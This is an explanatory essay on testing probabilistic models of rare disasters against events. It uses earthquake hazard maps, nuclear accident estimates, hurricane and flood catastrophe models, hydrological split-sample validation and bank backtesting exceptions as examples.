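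A longer record from one place can be used instead of records from many places. *Validation of seismic hazard curves using a calibrated 14 ka lacustrine record* uses 14,000 years of shaking traces in Austrian lake sediments. Over that time, a 500-year event should happen about 28 times and a 100-year event about 140 times, so even a rough count would distinguish the two rates. But the test works only if the sediments recorded shaking in the same way throughout and the rate of earthquakes has stayed roughly constant since the end of the last ice age.

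### Testing the parts

A hazard model combines many smaller claims, and some of them are much easier to test than the final probability. More than six years before the Tohoku earthquake, seismologists had tested an important part of the Japanese hazard map, and that part had failed.

In 1980, two researchers compared the largest known earthquakes in different subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where the sinking plate was young and moving fast. The plate off Tohoku didn't fit this description, so a magnitude 9 earthquake there seemed impossible. The same rule implied a maximum of about magnitude 8 for Sumatra, but a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck there in December 2004. The pattern disappeared once researchers included that earthquake and better data on plate movements. Stein, Geller and Liu explain that the Japanese hazard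 map did not yet reflect the revised view by 2011.

A single event was informative in this case because it was almost impossible under the rule. The absence of an event can also be informative if a model gave the event a high enough probability. Near Parkfield in California, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In 1985 the USGS predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993, but it didn't come until 2004.

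If the prediction was right, there was a 5% chance of no earthquake by then. If such earthquakes come at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of none in eight years is about 70%. The eight years without an earthquake favored random timing by about 14 to 1, far more than the 1.13 to 1 that 15 quiet years gave model A. This is evidence against regular earthquakes at Parkfield, but weaker evidence against the many hazard maps that assume regularity on other faults.

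Testing a model's parts separately works only if the parts combine as the model assumes. The Japanese mapmakers divided the trench off Tohoku into segments and assumed they would not break together. For the segment off Miyagi, they gave a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years. Even if the map had given the right earthquake rate for every segment, it would still have failed, because in 2011 five segments broke together and released about 150 times as much energy as the expected earthquake.

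### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied them since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Plant operators must report equipment failures and other abnormal events. For each serious report, analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. They call the event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

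In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

Adding these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) and has:

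- one event with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage
- ten events with a 1 in 1,000 chance
- 100 events with a 1 in 10,000 chance

Each line contributes 0.01 expected accidents, for a total of 0.03 in 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident in about 33,000 reactor-years. The estimate uses 111 events, even though no core was damaged.

It also relies on the model to estimate how likely a near miss was to become an accident. If the analysts treat two pumps as independent when one flood could stop both, they will underestimate the danger in every event that involves those pumps. The programme tests how often things start to go wrong much better than it tests whether they would have ended in disaster. A plant that reports more of its failures will also look more dangerous than one that hides them. Anyone who counts near misses elsewhere, including with AI systems, will need reliable reports and a model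 of how a near miss could become an accident.

Earthquake modellers make a similar inference when they estimate the rate of great earthquakes from smaller ones. Earthquakes are about ten times as common for each step down in magnitude. Mulargia and colleagues show that this rule fits worldwide data well up to about magnitude 7.7, but that larger earthquakes are rarer than it implies, and the gap grows with magnitude. Modellers who used the rule to estimate the number of very large earthquakes from small ones would therefore expect too many.

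### The reactor record

One of the best-known early estimates of a rare disaster comes from the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

American plants had run for only about 200 reactor-years between the study and the accident. The chance of a core melt in that time was 1% at the study's rate and 18% at a rate of one in 1,000 reactor-years, so the accident was evidence for the higher rate by about 18 to 1.

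This calculation stops at the accident, which is the least favorable moment for the study. By the end of 2025, American plants had run for roughly 4,800 reactor-years since its publication, without another core melt. The chance of exactly one core melt in that time is:

- at one in 20,000: 19%
- at one in 2,000: 22%
- at one in 1,000: 4%

The longer record favors the study's rate over one in 1,000 by nearly 5 to 1, whereas the record in 1979 favored one in 1,000. It still can't distinguish one in 20,000 from one in 2,000. The uneventful years after Three Mile Island also come from somewhat different plants, because the Commission required better training, instruments and procedures after the accident.

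Suvrat Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, pooled worldwide experience and used Bayesian methods to compare the nuclear industry's predictions with the accidents that had happened. He concluded that the record rules out the predictions with very high confidence.

The strength of the case depends on which predicted rate is tested and on whether one counts accidents or melted reactors. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate predicted in 1975 implies about one core melt. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as one accident each, the chance of three or more at that rate is 8%. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors raises the total to five, and the chance of five or more is 0.4%. The 0.4% figure assumes that reactors melt independently, although one tsunami disabled all three at Fukushima. At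 a claimed rate of one in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would be only 0.1%.

A defender of the 1975 study can fairly object to including Chernobyl, because the study analysed two American plants and the Soviet reactor had a very different design. A defender of a newer reactor can object to all three accidents for the same reason, but then has almost no record to support the lower rate. Critics can also add accidents, such as the melting of some fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980.

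Three Mile Island was better evidence about how accidents happen than about how often they happen. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

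## Whether to test on a new event or refit the model to it

A team can use a new event to test a model or to improve it, but each use interferes with the other. If the flood team adds the years up to 2024 to its record, it has three floods in 43 years, and its estimate of the yearly chance rises from 5% to 7%, which turns the levee's 20-year flood into a 14-year one. But the team can then no longer cite the 2024 flood as independent evidence for its model. If it sets the flood aside as a test, the town keeps planning with an estimate that leaves out the most recent flood.

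The team can calculate how much accuracy it loses by holding data back. If the true chance is 5% a year, the standard error (the typical error) of an estimate is about 3.4 percentage points with 40 years of records and 4.9 with 20 years. A team that reserves half its record for testing therefore gives the town a model with errors about 40% larger. The accuracy lost by holding back a single event depends on how much that event should change the estimate.

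### How far one earthquake should move an estimate

*Bayes and BOGSAT* (Stein, Spencer and Brooks, 2015) treats revising a hazard map as a question of how much confidence the mapmakers had in the map. BOGSAT stands for "Bunch Of Guys Sitting Around a Table" and refers to experts choosing the many values that data don't determine.

We can put numbers on their example of a coin that lands heads four times in a row. Someone who trusts the coin as firmly as if they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails should now put the chance of another head at 54 in 104, or 52%. Someone at a magic show, who trusts it only as much as if they had seen one head and one tail, should say 5 in 6, or 83%. The second person's estimate fits the four tosses much better, but it will give much worse forecasts if the coin is fair.

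For earthquakes, suppose a mapmaker's best estimate of the yearly rate on a fault is μ, with a standard deviation σ that expresses how unsure the mapmaker is. If earthquakes come at random and one strikes after a single year, the estimate becomes:

new mean = μ × (1 + σ²/μ²) / (1 + σ²/μ)

The formula assumes that the mapmaker's uncertainty follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve for a rate that can't be negative. This has a convenient interpretation. The earlier opinion counts as much as an imaginary record of μ²/σ² earthquakes in μ/σ² years, and the mapmaker simply adds the real earthquake and the real year to it. For a starting rate of 0.02 a year, or one earthquake in 50 years, the results are:

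| σ | Imaginary record | New rate per year | New average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 earthquakes in 800 years | 17/801 = 0.021 | 47 years |
| 0.02 | 1 earthquake in 50 years | 2/51 = 0.039 | 25.5 years |
| 0.04 | a quarter of an earthquake in 12.5 years | 1.25/13.5 = 0.093 | 11 years |

All three mapmakers would have published the same map, but after the same earthquake one should barely change the rate while another should raise it almost fivefold. Stein, Spencer and Brooks point out that the calculation also works backwards, so a mapmaker who doubles the rate after one earthquake can't have been very confident in the old figure, whatever the map seemed to imply.

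Years without earthquakes count too. If the mapmaker in the middle row sees 49 quiet years after the earthquake, the estimate falls back to 2/100, the same rate as before the earthquake. A mapmaker who updates the estimate only after earthquakes will miss this decline. If three earthquakes occur in 150 years, as expected at a rate of 0.02, counting every year gives 4/200, or 0.02. Counting only the three years with earthquakes gives 4/53, or 0.075, which is nearly four times too high, even though each revision would have looked like a sensible response to new evidence.

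### Japan's map after Tohoku

After the 2011 earthquake, the makers of Japan's national hazard map raised the estimated hazard along the east coast, where the earthquake struck, and also along the west coast. The formula above can't describe this revision. The old map had excluded a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero because it only multiplies. The mapmakers therefore had to change what the model allowed. The formula also can't explain the increase on the west coast, because an earthquake off the east coast adds nothing to the count for western faults. The mapmakers had probably lost faith in assumptions they used on both coasts.

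It is unclear whether the estimated hazard on a fault should rise or fall after the fault breaks. If great earthquakes happen at random, another one raises the estimated rate. If strain builds up and releases in a cycle, another is unlikely for a long time afterwards. Stein, Spencer and Brooks note that it is hard to tell from the available records which view is right. They add that raising the hazard after an earthquake will improve a map if the average time between earthquakes is short compared with the period the map covers, and make it worse if that time is much longer. Raising the hazard on a fault that breaks every 3,000 years would therefore make a 50-year map worse.

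Italy's mapmakers also updated their 1999 hazard map to reflect the 2002 Molise earthquake. Such changes improve the match with past earthquakes, but mapmakers rarely measure the improvement with a metric chosen beforehand. Stein, Spencer and Brooks ask them to list every value they change and say whether they changed it because of an earthquake since the last map or because of older data they had overlooked. Readers could then tell which earthquakes the mapmakers had already used in the new map.

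### Six earthquakes near Oklahoma City

Refitting is most urgent when the process itself has changed, but a simple refit then works badly. In parts of the central United States, injecting wastewater deep underground appears to have set off large increases in earthquakes. Baker and Gupta, in *Bayesian Treatment of Induced Seismicity in Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, studied earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more within 25 kilometres of a point in Oklahoma City, with aftershocks removed. There were three in the 35 years to February 2009, three more in the next 11 months, and 37 in total by May 2015.

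A constant-rate model with a very weak prior on the rate, refitted in January 2010, gives 0.18 earthquakes a year. That is nearly double the estimate from 11 months earlier, but it implies only about one earthquake in the following 5.4 years, when 31 occurred. The refit failed even though it used all the data, because it averaged the 11 relevant months with 35 quiet years.

Baker and Gupta therefore let the model include a date on which the rate changed. They average over all possible dates, because picking one by eye would risk the kind of overfitting that produced the model with the sevens. They adopt the new rate only if the evidence for a change exceeds 100 to 1. Each estimate uses only the earthquakes recorded up to that point, so anyone can test it against later ones. The test is pseudo-prospective because they chose the example knowing about the surge.

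### Splitting the record in hydrology

Hydrologists have measured how holding data back from fitting affects a model, because a river gauge gives them a new observation every day. They usually test a model on held-out data, which they call a split-sample test. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) made it the basis of a hierarchy of tests, in which a model must pass harder tests if it has a harder job, such as predicting flows under a different climate or land use. Klemeš considered complete success in these tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

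Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, asked whether split-sample testing, which holds back some years of data to check a model, makes the final model worse. They took 25 years of data from three North American river basins, used one year to warm up the models and set aside eight for a final test. They fitted two models to random selections of one to 16 of the remaining years, and repeated this 30 times. The models fitted to all 16 years did best in the final test. Split-sample testing also led modellers to throw away good parameter values when a model did worse in the checking years only because those years were unusual.

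A much larger experiment came to the same conclusion. In *Time to Update the Split Sample Approach to Hydrological Model Calibration*, Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022) tested the same two models on 463 basins across the United States, dividing 35 years of data in 50 ways. They built each version as if in a given year, such as 1990, fitting it to some of the years of data available by then and sometimes checking it on others. They then scored every version on the years after the build date.

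Fitting the model to older years and checking it on newer ones, the most natural way to imitate forecasting, gave worse results in every analysis in the study. The most robust choice was to fit the model to all the data and skip validation. Bierkens (2022), an editor of the journal that published the study, wrote that using all the data almost always gave the best results. He found the case convincing but wanted to see it tested with other types of model.

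Shen and colleagues needed a very large validation, on years the models had never seen, to show that validation was a poor use of data. Their advice helps get the best predictions from a model someone has already decided to use. It leaves open Klemeš's question of whether to use the model at all, because a model fitted to the whole record can't be judged by how well it matches that record.

Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023), a group that included Mai, one of the three researchers behind the large experiment, responded in *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation*. They consider it imperative to build and evaluate models on different data, and they compare a model to a student. If the exam repeats the homework, the teacher can't tell whether the student understood the material or memorised it. They also criticise the usual split by date, because the early years may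 contain mostly low flows and the later ones mostly floods, which is like examining the student on a topic the course never covered.

In their most promising remedy, the modeller first cross-validates the model by leaving out one part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, scoring it on the missing part and repeating this for every part. If there is no sign of overfitting, the modeller then fits the final version to all the data. Shen's thesis, *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, adds a second experiment with 44 ways of splitting the data and 1.7 million test runs. It similarly recommends that modellers rebuild the model on all available data after their validation experiments and before anyone uses it. Little of the dispute now remains, at least for daily river flows.

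This result is not good evidence about rare events, which supply far less data for each parameter. Sixteen years contain about 5,800 daily flows, and the two models, as Arsenault and colleagues used them, have 6 and 21 adjustable parameters. Flows on neighbouring days are similar, so they hold less information than 5,800 independent values would, but still plenty for each parameter. The California hybrids had three parameters and at most 31 earthquakes. Arsenault and colleagues also chose rivers with no trend in their flow. Where the climate is shifting, a model's success over the next eight years is weaker evidence that it will succeed over the next fifty. *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (Coron, Andréassian and colleagues, 2012) describes a test for that case, in which three models were fitted to one ten-year window and checked on all the others across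 216 Australian basins.

Cross-validation is also a weak test when there are only a few events. Leaving out one year at a time from the flood team's 40 years gives a combined probability of about 1 in 11,200 for the plain model and 1 in 81 for the model with a separate rate for years ending in 7. Cross-validation thus favors the absurd model by about 139 to 1, because whichever flood is left out, the other still supports a higher rate for years ending in 7. The dry years ending in 7 lower that model's probability, but not nearly enough to change the result, and the model's flaw became clear only with the 2024 flood.

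### Hurricane rates after 2005

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, and the three main catastrophe modelling firms then refitted their models. RMS replaced the long-run average in its standard model with a forecast for the five years from 2006 to 2010. On the advice of a panel of hurricane experts, it raised the rate of major hurricanes striking the United States by more than 30%. According to Digital Insurance's *New RMS View of U.S. Hurricane Activity Rates Increases Losses by 40%*, the change raised expected yearly losses by 40% for the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% for the coast further north.

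RMS measured the 40% increase against the average for 1900 to 2005. Against an average that stopped before 2004, the increase was closer to 50%. Adding the 2004 and 2005 seasons to the record therefore raised the long-run average by only about 7% (1.5/1.4). The rest of the increase came from a judgement that the high activity seen in the Atlantic since 1995 would last at least another five years.

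In October 2006, near the end of a season in which no hurricane hit the United States, RMS convened a second panel, with seven scientists. According to Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006), the company kept the 40% increase for 2007 to 2011. RMS submitted the new model to Florida's commission on hurricane loss models, then withdrew it.

Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane catastrophe model, checked the forecasts after three years. The firms hadn't published how many hurricanes they expected, so Clark (2009) derived the number by applying each firm's predicted rise in nationwide losses (40% for RMS) to the long-run averages.

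| 2006–2008 | Long-run average | RMS forecast, as Clark derived it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes in the Atlantic | 17.7 | 25.2 | 19 |
| Hurricanes striking the US | 5.1 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses | $30 billion | $42 billion | $13.3 billion |

The models looked worse over the full five years. Clark's final report, quoted in Pielke (2011), found minimal insured losses in four of the five years and no sign of skill in the near-term models. Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011) gives the total losses she calculated from the three firms' forecasts, which ranged from about $60 billion to $68 billion. Actual losses were about $15 billion.

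But the old long-run average would have predicted $50 billion, which was also far too high. The number of hurricanes varies less than the losses, but it is still weak evidence. Four strikes in three years were about twice as likely at the long-run rate of 1.7 a year as at the 2.4 a year that Clark derived for RMS. Each further year without a strike would double that ratio, so after two it would still be only about 8 to 1. Clark's figure may also be too high because, as she acknowledges, part of the forecast rise in losses came from stronger hurricanes rather than more of them.

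A simple calculation in 2006 would have shown that five years was too short to test the RMS rate against the long-run rate. Over five years, the RMS rate implies 12 strikes and the long-run rate 8.5. A test that rejects the RMS rate after six or fewer strikes would wrongly reject it 4.6% of the time if it is right, but would correctly reject it only 26% of the time if the long-run rate is right. Raising that 26% to 80% would take about 27 years of data. RMS therefore changed premiums along the whole coast based on a forecast that nobody could properly test before it expired.

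When the modelling firms defended themselves in PropertyCasualty360 (2011), RMS said that its rates describe what to expect on average over many five-year periods. This is true of any probability, but RMS made the forecast for particular years with a particular climate, so the same rate will never apply to many periods.

David Smith of EQECAT, another of the three firms, argued that the result depends on the starting year. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, close to the $12 billion to $13 billion in the models. His longer period includes 2004 and 2005, the two seasons that had prompted the new forecasts. Those seasons account for about $90 billion of the period's $105 billion in losses, so the agreement comes mostly from losses the modellers already knew about. Smith argued more convincingly that a few years of hurricane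 losses can't establish much about any model.

RMS also used the same two seasons in a way that is easier to defend. It used insurance claims to revise its estimates of how much damage a given storm does and how far repair costs rise after a disaster. Two seasons provide little evidence about how often hurricanes occur, but they produce a great many claims, and each one is a separate observation of how wind or water affected a building. A single event can therefore justify a large change to one part of a model and almost none to another.

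One disaster can also reveal something the model lacked. Muir-Wood's *The lessons from "last year's" catastrophes* says that RMS's modellers still learn mainly from actual disasters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they took a more pessimistic view of flood defences, which can fail before water reaches the top. After the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, they concluded that they should model liquefaction as a separate hazard, in which shaken soil behaves like a liquid. Neither change depended on estimating a rate from one event.

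### Scoring first, then updating

The flood team can both test the model and refit it, as long as it tests first. After the 2024 flood, the team looks up the probability that the frozen model gave to a flood that year, records the score, and only then adds the flood to the data. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this approach in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". He proposed judging a forecaster by the whole series of forecasts, each made from the data available at the time.

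The mathematics shows that nothing goes to waste. The probability of a whole record is a product of one-step forecasts:

Pr(record) = Pr(year 1) × Pr(year 2, given year 1) × Pr(year 3, given years 1 and 2) × ...

Suppose the team had started in 1982 with every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Its forecast for each year is then the number of floods so far plus one, divided by the number of years so far plus two:

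- 1982: 1/2, since there are no data yet
- 1987, after five dry years: 1/7, or 14%
- 1988, after the first flood: 2/8, or 25%
- 2022, after two floods in 40 years: 3/42, or 7.1%
- 2024, after two more dry years: 3/44, or 6.8%
- 2025, after the new flood: 4/45, or 8.9%

The probabilities that these forecasts gave to what happened from 1982 to 2021 multiply to 1 in 31,980, the same figure that the Bayesian average over all constant rates gave earlier. Each year was used once as a test and then as data. But the team could calculate all of this in 2022, so the forecasts for those 40 years are still pseudo-prospective.

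The score also helps the team decide how to revise the model. If the frozen model gave the event a chance of several per cent, applying the updating rule is enough. If it gave the event almost no chance, as the Japanese map did in places, changing the value of an existing parameter is unlikely to be enough. A team that refits first may never find out which case applies, because the refitted model will match the event in both.

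Testing the old model on the new event doesn't need to delay a safety measure. The team can calculate the score in an afternoon if it kept a runnable copy of the model and chose the scoring rule in advance. The town can start raising its levee the same day.

More seriously, frequent updates leave very little data for testing each version. AIR, the third of the hurricane modelling firms, introduced a forecast in 2006 that raised expected losses by 40%. In 2007 it dropped the ocean temperature forecast from its method, and the increase fell to 16%. The 2006 version had been through only one hurricane season, which is too little to judge a model on. Clark had to combine two versions of AIR's model to get a result for the five-year comparison.

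Adding up the scores of successive versions of a model produces a longer record, but that record tests how a firm revises its models. It can show that the revisions have helped on average even when the current version is bad. The total can also include the same season more than once. RMS, now part of Moody's, still publishes a rolling five-year forecast next to its long-run rates, according to Moody's *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*. The forecasts for 2006 to 2010 and 2007 to 2011 share four of their five seasons, so a quiet spell makes both look bad and the second failure adds little evidence. A fairer method would score each season once, using the forecast in force when it began, and compare the total with that of the long-run rates.

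Most of the credit for a model's good score should carry over to the next version if the modellers have only applied the same fixed rule to one more year of data. It shouldn't if they have changed the model's structure, as they did when they turned HKJ into the California hybrids.

In *On the Use of a Bayesian Updating Technique*, Viallet, Humbert and colleagues (2008) correctly tested before updating, but still ran into this problem. A French hazard map from 2002 had implied far more shaking than instruments at nuclear plants recorded. In about 400 station-years (a station-year is one station running for one year), the instruments recorded shaking above 1% of the acceleration of gravity only once. The researchers then built a new model from 50 equally weighted combinations of assumptions, and reweighted them by how well each predicted the count at 39 stations over about 500 station-years.

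The poor score is for the 2002 map. The new map agrees better with the instrument records because its makers fitted it to them, and it has not yet been tested on other records. Shaking of 1% of gravity is also far too weak to damage a building. A combination of assumptions that correctly predicts the number of weak tremors could still be wrong about strong ones, and the reweighting would give it more weight.

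The best safeguard is to keep the old version running beside the new one and score both on every later event. The flood team could do this with almost no extra work, using its 5% model from 2022 and the 7% model that includes 2024. The revision raises the estimate by 40%, the same increase Clark attributed to RMS. Hurricanes strike the United States often enough to test such an increase with 80% power in about 27 years, but the same test would take roughly 900 years on a river that tops its levee once in 14 or 20 years.

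## How the choice of period, events and inputs changes the result

The flood team's model gives the same 5% chance of a flood every year, but how accurate it appears depends on which years it is compared with. The river topped its levee in 1987 and 2007. Someone who compares the model with the years from 1987 to 2007 finds two floods in 21 years, or 9.5% a year, and may conclude that the model's rate is about half what it should be. The years from 1988 to 2006 had no floods. The effect of choosing the period is easy to see with one levee, but much harder to spot in a comparison with thousands of insurance claims, where an analyst also has to decide which events to count, what inputs to give the model and how to measure the outcome.

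### A 4% match with flood claims

The US National Flood Insurance Program provides more than 90% of the country's residential flood insurance, and its claims are public. In *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) compared those claims with the models used to set the programme's prices, from Verisk (the owner of AIR), KatRisk and RMS. They divided the average annual loss by the amount of cover to compare portfolios of different sizes. The models' estimate was $1.80 for each $1,000 of cover, within 4% of the $1.74 from claims between 1978 and 2024, adjusted to 2022 conditions.

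These figures may change. Dusseau and colleagues have told the journal that the paper contains errors in its data and methods, and reviewers are assessing a major correction. The comparison still illustrates how much a result can depend on choices unrelated to the model.

The choice of period changes whether the models look too low or too high. Claims averaged $2.37 for 2000 to 2024, and the models are 24% too low for those years. That average and the one for 1978 to 2024 imply about $1.02 for 1978 to 1999, which makes the same models 76% too high for the earlier years.

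The result also depends on which modelled losses are included. The $1.80 leaves out all modelled losses beyond the 150-year level, and including them raises it to $2.63. Dusseau and colleagues chose that cutoff because they estimated that the worst year in the claims record was a 152-year event.

| Claims period | Claims per $1,000 of cover | Models with the cap ($1.80) | Models without the cap ($2.63) |
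|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1999 | $1.02 | 76% too high | 157% too high |
| 1978–2024 | $1.74 | 3% too high | 51% too high |
| 2000–2024 | $2.37 | 24% too low | 11% too high |

Each of these six results has some merit. A long period contains more of the rare years that cause most of the damage. A recent period is closer to today's climate and buildings, but it spreads Hurricane Katrina and the other large losses since 2005 over fewer years. Dusseau and colleagues add that the claims record understates today's risk in any period, because it has no losses from places that flooded before anyone had built there. New flood defences bias the record in the opposite direction.

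The cap is sensible because a 47-year record has only about a 27% chance of including a year beyond the 150-year level, so most such records lack the losses that raise the modelled average. But this record includes a 152-year event, which therefore appears once in 47 years, about three times as often as in the model. The capped model and the record could therefore agree because two distortions offset each other. An insurer also has to charge for the rare years, so it needs the $2.63 figure, which did not match the record.

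The amount removed, $1.02 billion a year, is also suspicious. If the cap removes one year in 150, losses in those years must average about $150 billion, more than the $107 billion of adjusted claims for all 47 years. If Dusseau and colleagues capped the inland and coastal curves separately, that average could be about half as large. Both amounts seem high for a programme with $1.3 trillion of cover.

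### How much a match can show

To show how uncertain the models are, Dusseau and colleagues calculate a standard deviation of $5.39 billion for Verisk and $5.46 billion for KatRisk, and note that the average claims of $2.27 billion a year fall well within that range. But their formula gives the spread of a single year's loss. An average over 47 years varies much less:

- standard error of a 47-year average: 5.4/√47 = $0.79 billion, or 35% of the average claims
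- standard error of a 25-year average: 5.4/√25 = $1.08 billion

If these averages roughly follow a normal distribution, a perfect model would come within 4% of a 47-year record about 9% of the time, and a model that was 30% too high would do so about 8% of the time. The match is therefore almost no evidence that the models are right. The 24% shortfall is equally weak evidence that they are wrong, because it is about 0.7 of a standard error.

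The vendors could also have seen most of the claims. In *Evaluating U.S. Flood Model Loss Output with Historical Loss Experience*, Verisk explains that it used $70 billion of these claims, from 1978 to 2018, to check the flood models it updated in 2020. Those 41 years make up most of the 47 in the later comparison. For those years the comparison is a hindcast, because Verisk's researchers had the claims while they could still change the models, although Verisk calls the check validation, which is different from fitting the models to the claims. KatRisk and RMS could have used the same public data.

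The cleanest test would use only losses that occurred after the vendors ran their models on the policies in force on 31 May 2022. The main comparison doesn't score those losses separately. A separate score would have shown very little, because the standard error for two and a half years is about $3.4 billion, which is larger than the average loss. But someone could start such a score now and add each year's losses to it.

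Standards for agreement also vary. Verisk (2020) compared its model of flooding from rain outside hurricanes with claims up to 2018. The model gave losses of $2 billion a year, and the claims came to $1.5 billion a year. The company considers this a good match because its 10,000 simulated years include disasters, such as levee failures, that 40 real years may not. RMS defended its hurricane model in the same way. In both cases, the same defense could be made for a model whose estimates were simply too high.

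Verisk had to choose a period for climate data as well as for claims. Its researchers adjusted the simulated rainfall to data from 1981 to 2018, then compared it with rain gauge records from 1989 to 2018. The simulated extremes were 3% to 6% higher than the gauge readings. Because the second period falls within the first, this mostly shows that the adjustment worked. The researchers also took it as solid evidence that the model would suit the next ten years, but nobody can fully test that forecast until about 2030.

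National totals can also hide large local errors. Dusseau and colleagues compared three Florida flood models by zip code. The two that agreed best had an r² of 0.47, so one model's losses accounted for less than half of the variation in the other's. For the worst pair, r² was 0.10. In some zip codes, one model gave almost no loss and another gave nearly $100 per $1,000 of cover. At least one of them must be badly wrong there, even if both have the right total for the state. Such errors matter to a family choosing a house, even if they may not matter to an insurer with policies across Florida.

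### Which thirty years of hurricanes?

Hurricane losses depend even more on the period. RMS's *Principles of Model Validation* (2012) compares the company's modeled average annual loss for US hurricanes, $13.1 billion, with every 30-year average since 1900. Those averages range from $4.1 billion to $20.3 billion, so the modeled loss is more than three times the lowest and 35% below the highest. It is 64% above the average for the 30 years to 2010, the period a user would most naturally choose.

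RMS concludes that 30 years are too few and uses 110 instead, which gives an average of $11.5 billion. This is a much better test, but still a weak one. According to the company's simulations, even if $13.1 billion is correct, a 110-year average has only a 50% chance of falling between $11 billion and $15 billion. One more year like 1926, when a hurricane struck Miami, would raise the average from $11.5 billion to $12.6 billion.

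The $11.5 billion is also partly a model result. Reliable insured losses don't exist for the early storms, so RMS ran each storm through its own damage model, using the buildings of 2011. If the model overstated the damage from any given wind by 30%, both averages would be 30% too high and the ratio between them wouldn't change. The comparison therefore mainly tests how often the model produces each kind of storm, and RMS has to test the damage estimates separately, against claims.

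For those claims, RMS instead recommends using only the last 20 to 25 years, because older losses need such large adjustments. The 1926 hurricane originally caused $105 million of damage. One published method multiplies that by 1,495 to get $157 billion in 2005 terms, so any error in the original figure grows by the same factor. RMS has good reasons for both choices, but a reader who sees only the results needs to know that the same model was compared with 110 years of data for one purpose and 20 to 25 for another.

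### Seventeen earthquakes, then twelve

CSEP fixes the test period before the earthquakes happen, so nobody can choose one afterwards that favours a model, but the period can still determine the result. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) tested the forecasts from the original California experiment on both 2006 to 2010 and 2011 to 2015. Removing aftershocks left 17 earthquakes in the first period and 12 in the second.

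Four forecasts predicted significantly too many earthquakes for 2006 to 2010, and eleven did for 2011 to 2015. HKJ, the best forecast of the original experiment, passed the count test in the first period and failed it in the second, although the forecast had not changed.

A forecast based on the long-run average would also have passed in one five-year period and failed in the other. California had 179 such earthquakes in the 40 years to 2006, or about 22 every five years. If 22 is the right average and earthquakes occur independently, the chance of 17 or fewer is 17%, so the forecast passes. The chance of 12 or fewer is 1.5%, which is below the test's 2.5% cutoff, so the forecast fails. It also fails over the full ten years, since the chance of 29 or fewer when 44 are expected is about 1%.

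This could mean that the forecast is too high for present conditions, or that quiet decades like this one are more common in California than the test assumes. Earthquake rates tend to vary more than they would if earthquakes were independent, even after seismologists remove the aftershocks. Strader and colleagues concluded that five years is too short to judge a forecast's long-term reliability.

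Two USGS models, by contrast, passed the count test in both five-year periods but predicted too few earthquakes for the 40 years, while HKJ's total was consistent with the 40 years. The USGS totals therefore look more reliable than HKJ's when tested only on the decade from 2006, but less reliable when tested on the longer record. The longer record favors HKJ somewhat unfairly, because HKJ was built using earthquakes from 1981 onwards.

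Some of the difference may come from how each group defined an aftershock. The USGS modellers used a method that removes more earthquakes than the one Strader and colleagues applied to the test data. A model built from fewer earthquakes forecasts fewer main shocks, so even if all its other estimates were correct, it would score better in a quiet decade and worse over 40 years.

The same years can also be a prospective test for some models and a retrospective test for others. The original forecasts were submitted before 2006, so 2006 to 2010 was a prospective test for them. The USGS published its two models in 2008 and 2009, and Strader and colleagues rightly class those years as retrospective for them. A table that ranks all the models on 2006 to 2010 without marking this difference treats forecasts and partial hindcasts as the same kind of test.

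### Excusing the exceptions of 2020 and 2021

Banking regulators have removed events partway through a test. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, sharp market moves caused many banks to lose more than their value-at-risk on several days within a few weeks. Under the zones described earlier, those exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements and stayed in the count for a year.

In June 2020, EU Regulation 2020/873 added Article 500c to the Capital Requirements Regulation. It allowed supervisors, in exceptional circumstances and for individual banks, to leave exceptions out when calculating the multiplier. The exceptions had to fall between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2021, and they could not result from deficiencies in the bank's model. In March 2020, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had instead kept the exceptions in the count but let banks offset the higher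 multiplier by reducing another part of their market-risk capital.

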